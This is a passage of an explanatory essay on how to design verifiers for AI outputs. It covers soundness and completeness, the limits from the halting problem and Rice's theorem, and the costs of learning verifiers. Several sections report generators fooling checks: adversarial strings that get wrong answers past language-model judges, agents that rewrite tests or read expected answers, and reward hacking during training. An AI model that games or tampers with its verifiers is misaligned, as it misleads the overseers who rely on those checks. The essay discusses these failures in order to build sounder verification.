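# Building verifiers for AI outputs: what they must guarantee and why they are harder to build than single outputs are to judge

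## What is a verifier, and what must it guarantee?

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects the outputs of an AI system. Its builders fix the procedure before they see the outputs, then apply it unchanged to all of them. A set of automatic tests for a computer program is a verifier. So is a proof checker, a program that confirms that every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, becomes a verifier when someone instructs it to grade answers and then acts on the grades.

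Interest in verifiers has grown because AI systems now write proofs, programs and analyses faster than qualified people can read them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case where a scientific problem has no automatic test, so an expert still has to confirm the result, and there can be more candidate results than experts have time to check. A good enough verifier could do part of that checking.

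The generator is the AI system or person that produces the output, which may be a number, a proof, a program, a travel plan or an entire trained model. The specification is the written condition that the output must meet. For example, a program may have to return the items of any list in ascending order, with none lost or added. The verifier decides whether the output meets the specification, sometimes using evidence supplied with the output.

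Evaluating an output means judging one item by whatever means suit it. A programmer reviewing a proposed change, for example, can question its author, try an input that looks risky in this case, and stop when satisfied. The builder of a verifier has to decide beforehand how the procedure will treat outputs that nobody has written yet, including correct ones that look nothing like the builder's own solution. In *VerifierBench*, a benchmark in which AI agents write verifiers, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that a solver needs one valid solution, while a verifier must accept all valid solutions and reject the invalid ones.

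### Where verifiers are used

Much of the demand for verifiers comes from training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several responses to the same task, a verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that most open reasoning models now depend on this method, and that a widely used algorithm for it amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

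Developers also use verifiers to filter finished outputs. FunSearch, a system that makes mathematical discoveries by having a language model propose programs, accepts a program only after an evaluator has run it. Proof assistants such as Lean, which people use to write and check formal proofs, do the same for theorems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, counts such pairings of a generator with an automatic verifier among the clearest successes that outsiders can audit. A filter can also come before human review, as in the arrangement that Nie and colleagues study, where outputs that pass go on to a human expert.

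A verifier can also decide whether a new system goes into use. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes procedures in which a new model version, or a change to its tools and instructions, replaces the current one only after passing predefined comparisons. The output under test is then a whole model, and the specification must address how that model will later behave on untested inputs.

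### Soundness and completeness

A verifier's two guarantees come from the theory of computation. Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the output, and $w$ is any evidence supplied with the output. Theorists call the party that supplies the evidence the prover, and they treat the prover as untrusted.

Soundness limits what a wrong output can achieve. For every task $x$, every output $y$ that violates the specification, and all evidence $w$ that any prover might offer,

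$$\Pr[\,V(x,y,w)\ \text{accepts}\,] \le s .$$

Completeness protects the right ones. For every task $x$ and every output $y$ that meets the specification, there is some evidence $w$ for which

$$\Pr[\,V(x,y,w)\ \text{accepts}\,] \ge c .$$

The probabilities are over the verifier's own random choices, if it makes any. A verifier that makes none always gives the same verdict on a given output, so its soundness in this strict sense means $s=0$. A false acceptance occurs when the verifier accepts a wrong output. If no evidence comes with the output, $w$ is omitted from both lines.

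*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, in which the verifier sends the prover a series of queries and always accepts an honest prover with the right answer ($c=1$). Error probabilities can be very small where the task allows it. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on verifiers of this type, which have $s$ at most $2^{-23}$, about one in 8.4 million, and reject a valid proof with probability at most one in ten billion.

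A verifier that rejects everything is useless, yet it is perfectly sound ($s=0$) because it never accepts a wrong output. Accepting everything gives perfect completeness just as easily. The difficulty is getting both from one procedure, and a verifier that fails to do so can still have high accuracy. If one candidate solution in a hundred is valid, the verifier that rejects them all is right 99% of the time. Nie and colleagues give this as their reason for not using accuracy to judge verifiers for hard research problems.

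Yin and colleagues gave 19 language models the instructions and working environment for 222 tasks and asked each model to write a verifier for every task. They ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, some correct and some wrong. Every model's verifiers rejected wrong solutions more reliably than they accepted right ones. Across the models, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong solutions and accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of right ones. In the records the team analysed more closely, between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections came from verifiers that had rejected every case for their task. On one family of tasks, the verifiers written by GPT-5.6 Sol blocked all the deliberate attacks but accepted only 23.0% of the correct solutions.

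To keep such verifiers from scoring well, Yin and colleagues add the two percentages and subtract 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores zero and a perfect one scores 100. The best model in their common set-up, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.1. The instructions in *Veritas* (2026), a system that has language models write verifiers for agent tasks, forbid verifiers that are always true or always false.

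A verifier can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

How much completeness a verifier needs depends on its use. If a generator can easily try again, a false rejection requires one more attempt, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observe of proof checkers in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. But if valid solutions are rare and each might be a discovery, a false rejection can lose that discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on false rejections first, then look for the verifier that removes the most wrong candidates.

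### On average, or for every output

Percentages like these describe a verifier's average performance on a particular collection of outputs. The soundness condition above is a different kind of statement, because it holds for each wrong output separately. Written as a formula, the average version replaces "for every" with a draw from some distribution $D$ of tasks and outputs:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,V\ \text{accepts}\mid y\ \text{is wrong}\,] \le s .$$

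A verifier can meet the average version of the guarantee and still accept particular wrong outputs every time. Gupta and Joshi report that, in an audit of software that checks mathematical answers, one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A test set made up of small numbers would never reveal this flaw, and the measured rate of false acceptance would be very low. A generator that exploited the flaw could get a wrong answer accepted on any problem whose correct answer is at least 10,000.

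Error rates from careful audits also depend on the test collection. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), which presents a method for producing scientific training tasks, reports a test of its verifier on 1,200 labelled cases. The verifier accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs (0.38%) and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones (1.5%). Two of the three false acceptances were numbers off by one unit from the reference value, a difference within the verifier's tolerance. The verifier will accept outputs altered in this way every time, so the 0.38% figure depends on how many of them the audit happened to contain.

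Amit and colleagues show the limits of average accuracy with the example of a student who has an algebra question and a model that scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. The student can't tell from the score whether the model's answer to that question is correct. A sound verifier's guarantee covers that answer and every other, even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's specification. In their framework, the verifier must be sound for every input and output, but the model only has to prove its answers on most inputs drawn from a given distribution, because nobody can expect a trained model to be right everywhere.

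A guarantee for every output has to come from an argument about the checking procedure, since no test collection contains every output. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an example in which a language model outputs the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's $J$ requirements uniformly at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks any requirement, the check exposes this with probability at least $1/J$, no matter how well the model defends the schedule. One such check is weak evidence when $J$ is large, but its strength is known in advance and does not depend on who made the schedule or why.

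There is no comparable argument for a language model used as a verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study in which one model questions another about its answers, notes that soundness and completeness do not hold automatically for such a verifier, which may miss a flawed argument or reject a good one when the subject is near the limit of its competence. Its reliability therefore has to be measured, and the measurement gives only an average over the cases tested.

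### What a 1% error rate does

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of wrong outputs and correctly accepts 95% of right ones. The share of accepted outputs that are right still depends on the generator. Let $p$ be the fraction of its outputs that are right. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\Pr[\text{right}\mid\text{accepted}] = \frac{c\,p}{c\,p + s\,(1-p)} .$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right outputs and 1% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 1 time in 100, then out of 10,000 outputs the verifier accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about 49% of the accepted outputs are right. If the generator is right half the time, about 99% of the accepted outputs are right.

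| Generator is right | Accepted outputs that are right | Accepted outputs per right one | Average attempts per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 9% | 11.5 | 91 |
| 1 time in 100 | 49% | 2.0 | 52 |
| 1 time in 10 | 91% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 1 time in 2 | 99% | 1.0 | 2 |

The third column shows how many candidates an expert must read for each valid one, which Nie and colleagues want to reduce. This number rises steeply as problems get harder, which is when people most want help. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of training data for mathematical reasoning, derives the same relation for a verifier that never rejects correct work, and concludes that the risk of approving flawed solutions is higher for weaker models.

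False acceptance, as used above, is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) uses the similar term "false-accept rate" for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which was 2 of 101, or 2.0%. The two rates are close in that sample because 76 of the 177 outputs were wrong, which makes false acceptance 2 of 76, or 2.6%. For the generator that is right 1 time in 100, false acceptance is 1% but the paper's false-accept rate would be 51%.

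Many systems let the generator try again until an output passes. Retrying eventually produces an accepted output, but it doesn't improve the quality of what is accepted. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), which analyzes such loops, proves that if attempts are independent, the chance of ending up with a wrong output is the probability that an attempt is wrong and accepted, divided by the probability that it is accepted. This is again the error share from Bayes' theorem, and it doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

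Stroebl and colleagues saw this effect in practice on two collections of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the ordinary tests, then checked them against a much larger hidden set. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited retries, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. When the researchers also penalized each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program accepted after many attempts is more likely to be wrong.

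On a problem the generator cannot solve, every attempt is wrong, and retrying becomes an attack on the verifier whether or not anyone intends one. With false acceptance $s$ and $n$ independent wrong attempts, at least one passes with probability

$$1-(1-s)^n .$$

For $s=0.01$ and $n=300$, this probability is about 95%. Three hundred attempts is a small number for an automated system. The verifiers that Shu and colleagues use have $s$ at most $2^{-23}$, so the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is at most about 1 in 28,000. Reaching 95% would take at least about 25 million attempts.

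One way to reduce false acceptances is to check each output several times and accept it only if it passes every time. Whether this works depends on where the errors come from. If they come from random choices that the verifier makes afresh on each run, and any wrong output has at most a 1/3 chance of passing a run, then its chance of passing ten independent runs is at most 1 in 59,049. Repeated checking also lowers completeness. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out, every further check gives a true claim another chance to fail, and ten independent checks that each pass 95% of correct outputs will together pass only about 60%.

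Repeating a check helps far less when the verifier misses an error because of something in the output itself, such as an off-by-one mistake that it tends to overlook. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes a sequence of checks that share weaknesses. The wrong outputs that pass the early checks are the ones the verifier is worst at detecting, so later checks catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. In one example, half the outputs are right at the start and each check misses 30% of errors on average. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the outputs that pass five checks would be right. With a moderate correlation between checks, the figure is 95.3%, a failure rate about twenty times higher. If the verifier never catches a certain class of errors, more checks cannot raise reliability past a ceiling, which is about 95% when half the outputs are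 right and 5% of the wrong ones are in that class. Han recommends using checks of a different kind, such as another family of models or an external tool.

This arithmetic still overstates the verifier's reliability, because it assumes that wrong outputs arrive at random. A generator that searches for a flaw does better than 300 blind attempts, because it can use each rejection to choose the next attempt. Once it has found an output that passes, it can look for what made it pass and reuse that on other tasks without searching again. A verifier facing such a generator must therefore be judged on the worst output the generator can produce. A deterministic verifier either always accepts that output or always rejects it, and a false-acceptance rate of 1%, measured on mistakes that weren't chosen to exploit the verifier, doesn't show which.

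Measurements collected by Gupta and Joshi support this. On sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs for AI systems to repair, an attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of tasks in one attempt and on 28.5% when it could revise and resubmit. Search was much more effective against language-model judges. Short strings that researchers found by searching a judge's own output distribution pushed false acceptance above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That figure is an upper bound. More realistic additions to an answer produced false acceptance rates between 27.5% and 58% on the more vulnerable family of judges.

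Search can exploit a verifier's weaknesses even without an adversary. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026), a learned verifier scored randomly generated programs for small puzzles on surface features, without running them, and the program with the highest score was selected. With only one candidate, the selected program averaged 0.079 out of 1 when run. This result improved as the number of candidates grew to about 512, but fell back to 0.104 by 2,048, while the learned verifier's own score kept rising. Selecting programs by running them raised the result to 0.831 over the same range. The puzzles are tiny, and in a richer version of the experiment the results of the learned verifier's selections levelled off instead of getting worse. In both versions, though, picking the top scorer from a large enough pool turned harmless random errors into a systematic preference for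 them. Training a model against a verifier is a longer and more thorough search of the same kind, and it can produce reward hacking, where the model gets a high score without doing the task.

### What the formulas take for granted

A verifier's soundness and completeness are defined relative to its specification. A verifier can meet both definitions and still approve bad work, because the definitions assume that four other conditions hold.

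The specification has to match what people intended. *VerusEval* (2026), a benchmark for formal specifications written by language models, gives the extreme case, in which the condition on a program's result is always true, so even a flawless verifier will accept every program. Milder mismatches are more common and harder to see. For example, a checker that compares final answers will accept a correct number reached by invalid reasoning, which is a failure if the user wanted a proof rather than just the number.

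The checking procedure also has to run correctly, but checking programs, including proof checkers, have bugs. When Yin and colleagues audited existing verifiers for their benchmark, they discarded 35 tasks because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. In another task, the checker gave the same result when the browser failed to start as when the web page had no security problem. Such failures can also cause false rejections, so Zhang, Jia and colleagues recommend distinguishing a valid negative verdict from a check that never properly ran.

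The generator also must not be able to interfere with the check. An AI agent that can edit files may be able to rewrite the tests, replace the checking code or read the expected answers, and a soundness guarantee does not cover a verifier that the generator has altered. Developers therefore isolate the verifier and restrict the agent's access to it. Shu and colleagues run their verifier as a separate server that exchanges messages with the agent, and they keep the verifier's random seed out of the prover's input. The seed must stay hidden in the conference schedule example too, because a model that knew which requirement the organiser was going to check would need to get only that one right.

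Finally, a verifier must use few enough resources to be practical. Amit and colleagues build this into the definition, because a verifier with as much computing power as an honest prover could do the task itself. In practice, the limit is often money or people's time. A generator that is right 1 time in 100 needs about 52 checks for each acceptance at the error rates above, which is easy for a test that runs in a second but infeasible if each check takes a specialist a day.

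## Why is building a verifier harder than judging one output?

Someone judging a single output can decide how to check it after seeing it, but someone building a verifier must set the rule before seeing the outputs. Suppose the output is a program meant to sort lists. A judge who notices that it handles repeated items oddly can test it on lists with repeated items. The verifier's builder must have included such lists in the tests already.

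Someone judging a single program can also ask its author for a plainer version if it is hard to follow. Someone building a verifier can make it reject such programs, but must first define "hard to follow", and under that definition the verifier will sometimes reject a good program.

Writing the standard down is hard because judges know more than they can easily list. An experienced programmer would reject a sorting program that also deleted the user's files, even if nobody had mentioned files. A specification that covers only the contents and order of the list permits the deletion. The builder must either think of such conditions in advance or have a computer learn the standard from labelled examples. Theorems about sample size describe how many examples this requires.

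The generator may also produce its outputs after the verifier is finished, and by then it may have read the verifier's rules or learned by trial and error which outputs pass. A judge who suspects a trick can change methods, but the verifier applies the same rules to every output.

In logical notation, the difference lies in the order of two phrases, "for every output" ($\forall y$) and "there is a method" ($\exists M$ or $\exists V$):

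$$\forall y\;\exists M:\ M \text{ is right about } y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists V\;\forall y:\ V \text{ is right about } y .$$

Someone judging a single output can choose a method that suits it, while someone building a verifier needs one method that works for every output. A verifier that is right about every output can also judge any single one, so building it is at least as hard as judging the most difficult output it has to handle. The gap is sometimes tiny. For example, the same few rules determine whether any sudoku grid is correct, and a programmer can write them down in minutes. No such list of rules exists for most of the work people want from AI systems.

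### Why checking seems easy

Many people have the opposite intuition, that checking work is easier than producing it. Some of the support for this intuition comes from the theory of computation. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups. But if someone names the 300 people, a computer can check that they are all friends by looking up 44,850 pairs.

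P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class of those for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes", such as the list of 300 names. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. On 3 December 2026, it was still unknown whether P and NP are the same. Fortnow wrote that day that they are probably different, but that neither people nor machines are likely to prove it in Fortnow's lifetime. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Theorists had regarded that conjecture as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s.

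Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Generalising from NP therefore ignores the problems where checking is hard.

The argument matters because people want to delegate difficult work to AI systems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth describes a disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and that someone who believes this will also expect delegation to work in most areas. But delegation can fail even when checking work is easier than producing it, because checking may still be too hard for the people who have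 to do it.

### The program that halts

Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a single word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Some commenters on Wentworth's post objected that the two tasks don't match, because the generator picks one easy program while the verifier has to handle all of them. One commenter added that for any single program the question is trivially computable, because either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, though people may not know which. These objections weaken the example as a comparison between making one thing and checking one thing, but they also show what separates a judge from a verifier. For halting, the left-hand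 statement above is true and the right-hand one is false.

A version of Turing's proof shows what a generator gains by acting last. Take any verifier $V$ that reads a program's text, always finishes, and either accepts the program as one that halts or rejects it. Someone who has the text of $V$ can write a program $D$ that runs $V$ on $D$'s own text and then does the following:

- if $V$ accepts, $D$ runs forever;
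- if $V$ rejects, $D$ stops.

If $V$ accepted $D$, then $D$ would run forever and the acceptance would be false. A sound $V$ must therefore reject $D$. But then $D$ stops, so $V$ has rejected a program that meets the specification. Every sound verifier for halting wrongly rejects some program in this way, and the verifier's own code is enough to construct one.

A person who knows that $V$ is sound can judge $D$ correctly, because the argument just given proves that $D$ halts. The builder could add this argument to $V$, but the new verifier would fail on a different program. The person avoids this problem because they don't have to commit to a rule.

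$D$ does very little harm if the generator can easily produce something else. One critic of the post compared the problem to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments, but the person who ordered it can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts can send back any program whose halting isn't obvious. The verifier is still sound, but less complete because it rejects some programs that do halt.

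A reply defending the post argued that an adversary would instead look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't, so the customer would never think of sending it back. The critics conceded that such programs might exist, but expected that someone could point out the trick, after which the program would no longer seem obviously fine.

Both sides are right, but about different kinds of rule. Another commenter suggested accepting only programs with no loops and no recursive calls (code that runs itself again). If the rule also covers any outside code a program uses, one can prove that every accepted program halts, and an adversary gains nothing by knowing the rule. The rule also rejects many good programs, including one that counts to ten in a loop. "Send back whatever looks unclear to me" has no such proof, because an adversary can make a bad output look clear. Rejecting doubtful outputs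 is safe only when the builder can show that the remaining outputs are sound.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem extends the halting result to nearly everything people want to know about a program's behaviour. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato state it in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*: any nontrivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is undecidable if no procedure always finishes with a correct yes or no for every program. Sorting every list correctly is a nontrivial semantic property, so it is undecidable.

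Cousot and colleagues also prove a limit on verifiers that take a program and a statement about its behaviour and answer either "true" or "don't know". Such a verifier can be both sound and complete only in the trivial case where each statement holds for all programs or for none. Randomness doesn't remove this limit. If a randomised verifier always finished and accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones by a fixed margin, a slower procedure could try all its possible random choices, count the acceptances and decide the property.

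The theorem does not rule out proving that one particular program sorts correctly, or building a verifier that is sound but returns "don't know" too often. It also does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, or to whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input, which anyone can check by running it.

Evidence also makes a sound and complete verifier possible, but only for some properties. If a program comes with the number of steps after which it stops, a verifier can run it for that many steps and check whether it has stopped. This verifier is sound, and it is complete because every program that halts has such a number, although the number may be too large for the check to finish in anyone's lifetime. For the opposite property, running forever, no verifier can be sound and complete even with evidence. If one existed, a computer could run the program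 while trying every possible piece of evidence in turn. Eventually either the program would stop or the verifier would accept, and that would solve the halting problem.

### When checking cannot be harder than finding

In Wentworth's example, the generator can choose which program to write. Another commenter on the post showed that the comparison changes when the question is fixed. Take a decision problem, which is a family of yes-or-no questions such as whether a given network contains 300 mutual friends. A proof system for it defines what counts as evidence for a "yes" and how to check that evidence. Suppose an algorithm $A$ finds a proof in this system whenever one exists, and otherwise reports that there is none. We can then define a second proof system, in which the proof is always blank and checking means running $A$. Checking in the second system takes no more work than finding a proof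 in the first. So for a fixed decision problem, checking need never be harder than finding if we can choose the proof system.

Cousot and colleagues prove a similar result about programs. An analyser takes a program and finds a true statement about it, whereas a verifier has to confirm a statement that someone else proposes. Any analyser can serve as an equally powerful verifier by finding its own statement and checking whether it implies the proposed one. But when there are infinitely many possible statements, no general method turns verifiers into equivalent analysers, so finding is strictly harder than checking, which matches the common intuition.

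Neither result helps much with checking a language model's work, because both start from a finder already known to be correct. The blank-proof verifier contains all of $A$ and is exactly as sound as $A$. We can't assume that a language model is correct, so using a second run of the model as a verifier doesn't prove that the first run's output is right. Even with a trustworthy $A$, checking would take as much computation as solving the problem again. For the properties that Rice's theorem covers, no such $A$ exists.

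### A product of two primes

A small arithmetical example shows the difference between making, recognising and checking without using undecidable problems. The task is to produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes. This is easy to do by multiplying 13 by 17 to get 221. Someone who sees only 221 has to look for divisors, trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 before finding that 13 divides it, leaving 17. That search takes a minute. If the two primes have a thousand digits each, multiplying them is still quick, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recognise their product as such a number in a reasonable time.

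The check becomes easy again if the generator supplies the factors. The verifier multiplies 13 by 17 and checks that the result is 221. It must also test that 13 and 17 are prime, which can be done quickly even for numbers with a thousand digits. If the builder forgot the primality test, the verifier would accept 1,001 with the factors 7 and 143, even though 143 is 11 × 13. With both steps, the verifier is sound against any prover, because a number that isn't the product of two primes has no pair of factors that would pass. Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate. A generator that made the number by multiplying two primes already knows them, so providing the certificate takes almost no extra work.

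The example depends on factoring being hard. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, says that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible and that internet security depends on this. That claim needs some qualification as of late 2026. A quantum algorithm for fast factoring has existed for decades, but nobody has built a machine large enough to use it. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number, with a known algorithm and a lot of computing power. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor the 1,024-bit numbers, about 309 digits long, used in some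 old encryption keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

People then claimed on social media that someone had made a much larger advance by breaking RSA, the encryption system that relies on factoring. On 1 December Martin (2026) wrote in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that these claims were false. Four days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether factoring is still as hard as textbook writers assume. If factoring turned out to be easy, recognising a product of two primes would become easy too, and the example would no longer hold for large numbers.

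### Confirming a flaw and ruling out flaws

Security was the most practical part of the dispute over Wentworth's post. One defender of the post replied that writing secure software takes less effort than checking whether existing software is secure. A critic agreed for arbitrary software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to inspect everything. But the critic added that when someone correctly points out a flaw, other people can usually confirm it easily, and that AI systems could point out the flaws.

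The critic had good evidence that flaws are easy to confirm once someone points them out. In results from a contest for harmless-looking C programs that secretly misbehave, laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had shown them where to look. Someone who reports a disputed software vulnerability can also settle the dispute by carrying out the attack. Similarly, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map until Percy Heawood showed the error eleven years later.

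Kempe's proof also shows how long a flaw can go unnoticed. As another commenter observed, it is usually easy to confirm that a specific problem exists, but much harder to confirm that there are none. An AI reviewer can report flaws and a programmer can fix them, over and over, without either gaining a reason to believe that none remain. If a program has ten serious flaws and the reviewer has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds all ten is only about 35%.

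The same asymmetry appears in the formal examples. A list of names proves that a network contains a group of 300 mutual friends, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every network without such a group. The number of steps a program takes proves that it stops, but no method of proof covers every program that runs forever. "This software is secure" is like the harder claim in each pair, because it says that no successful attack exists.

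The post's defender also argued that some flaws are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. People would tend not to notice such flaws, so never having seen one is weak evidence that they are rare. The defender added that juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has correctly exposed another's mistake. The critic replied that researchers could look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see whether anyone can construct them on purpose. This is the better argument because it makes the disagreement testable. The jury example is weak because, as a third commenter noted, jurors may have misunderstood their instructions or chosen to ignore them.

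Cryptographers have long worked without proof that their systems have no weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographers usually come to trust a system after repeated attempts to break it have failed. The companies also say that the weaknesses their models found had always been there. The earlier attempts had therefore shown only that those attackers couldn't find the weaknesses with the methods they had.

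A verifier that accepts software whenever an AI reviewer reports no flaw has the same limit, because its soundness depends on the reviewer finding and reporting every serious flaw. The critic argued that a meaningful chance of catching a problem is enough to make delegation useful. That is reasonable when mistakes are easy to repair, but much less so when a single missed flaw could do great damage.

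### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei is more hopeful in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei observes that many tasks are far easier to check than to do, and proposes a "verifier's law" that training AI to do a task gets easier in proportion to the task's verifiability. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei defines verifiability by five conditions, most of which describe a checking procedure that somebody has already built.

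| Condition | What it requires | Does it assume a verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what good solutions are | No, it concerns the task |
| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes a few seconds | Yes, or a very quick human judge |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes |
| Low noise | The verdict follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible | Yes |
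| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Yes, one that gives scores |

Objective truth is the only condition that can hold before anyone builds anything, and it doesn't guarantee the other four. People may all agree that software should have no security holes and still lack a fast way to test for them. The low-noise condition is also weaker than soundness, because a close correlation between verdicts and quality describes only average performance.

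Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as preparing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise. Checking each new answer then takes almost no effort. This is the main economic argument for verifiers, because a builder's months of effort can serve millions of outputs, while a judge's effort serves only one. But the difficulty moves into the preparation, since someone has to solve the competition problem to write the key, or decide which tests are thorough enough.

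Preparing a list of answers in advance isn't always enough. Wei gives the example of asking someone to name a Dutch footballer. A verifier that relied only on a list of famous players could check many answers, but it would reject a correct answer that named a player who wasn't on the list. A verifier that accepted unlisted names would need another way to check them. Wei also gives cases where checking an idea takes longer than proposing it, such as a new diet, which anyone can invent in a sentence but which would take years to test.

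As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. This success tells us little about tasks that are hard to verify, because the benchmarks are a selected group. Wei acknowledges that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The defence of Wentworth's post makes the same point about everyday life, where people tend to outsource the tasks whose results they can check.

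The law is most convincing for problems like one that Wei takes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. The problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A short geometrical calculation is enough to check whether a proposed arrangement fits and how large the outer hexagon is. The builder can write this calculation once and use it on any arrangement, including ones that no person would think of.

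In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Rif A. Saurous separates the problems of complexity theory, which are already stated as computational tasks, from everyday questions such as which refrigerator would best fit a buyer's own long-term values. Counting all the solutions of a logical formula may take an impossibly long time, but the procedure is easy to describe. Nobody can write down a procedure for choosing the refrigerator, however much computing power is available, although the task sounds much simpler. If somebody could write a function that gave each refrigerator the right score, the buyer could run it on every model in the shop and take the one with the highest score.

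## How much more does it cost to learn a verifier that is never fooled?

When nobody can write down a checking rule, a computer may still be able to learn one from examples that an expert has labelled. Learning theorists measure how hard this is by its sample complexity, the number of examples that guarantees a good enough result whichever of the possible rules is the true one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) derives the sample complexity for verifiers that are right about typical outputs and for verifiers that no wrong output can fool. The second kind can require exponentially more examples.

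The outputs in this theory are chains of reasoning, such as step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. A verifier checks the steps in order. For each one, it reads the problem and the steps so far, then answers "yes" if the latest step is legitimate and "no" if it isn't. It accepts the chain if every answer is "yes". Otherwise it reports the first step that got a "no" as the first fault.

The learner starts with a finite class $H$ of candidate verifiers and uses the examples to choose among or combine them. The candidates could be twenty language models with different instructions, or all possible settings of one neural network. The number of candidates is $|H|$. One candidate, $h^*$, is perfect, but it isn't known which.

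### Being right about typical chains

The paper calls a verifier simple if it is accurate on chains from one fixed distribution, which contains both correct and faulty chains. An expert marks the first faulty step, if there is one, in each training example. The learner must find a verifier that errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new chains from the same distribution. It is allowed to fail with probability at most $\delta$, because its training sample might be unrepresentative.

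The method is to pick any candidate that agrees with all the labels. A candidate with an error rate of at least $\varepsilon$ agrees with $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $|H|$ such candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$. This falls below $\delta$ once

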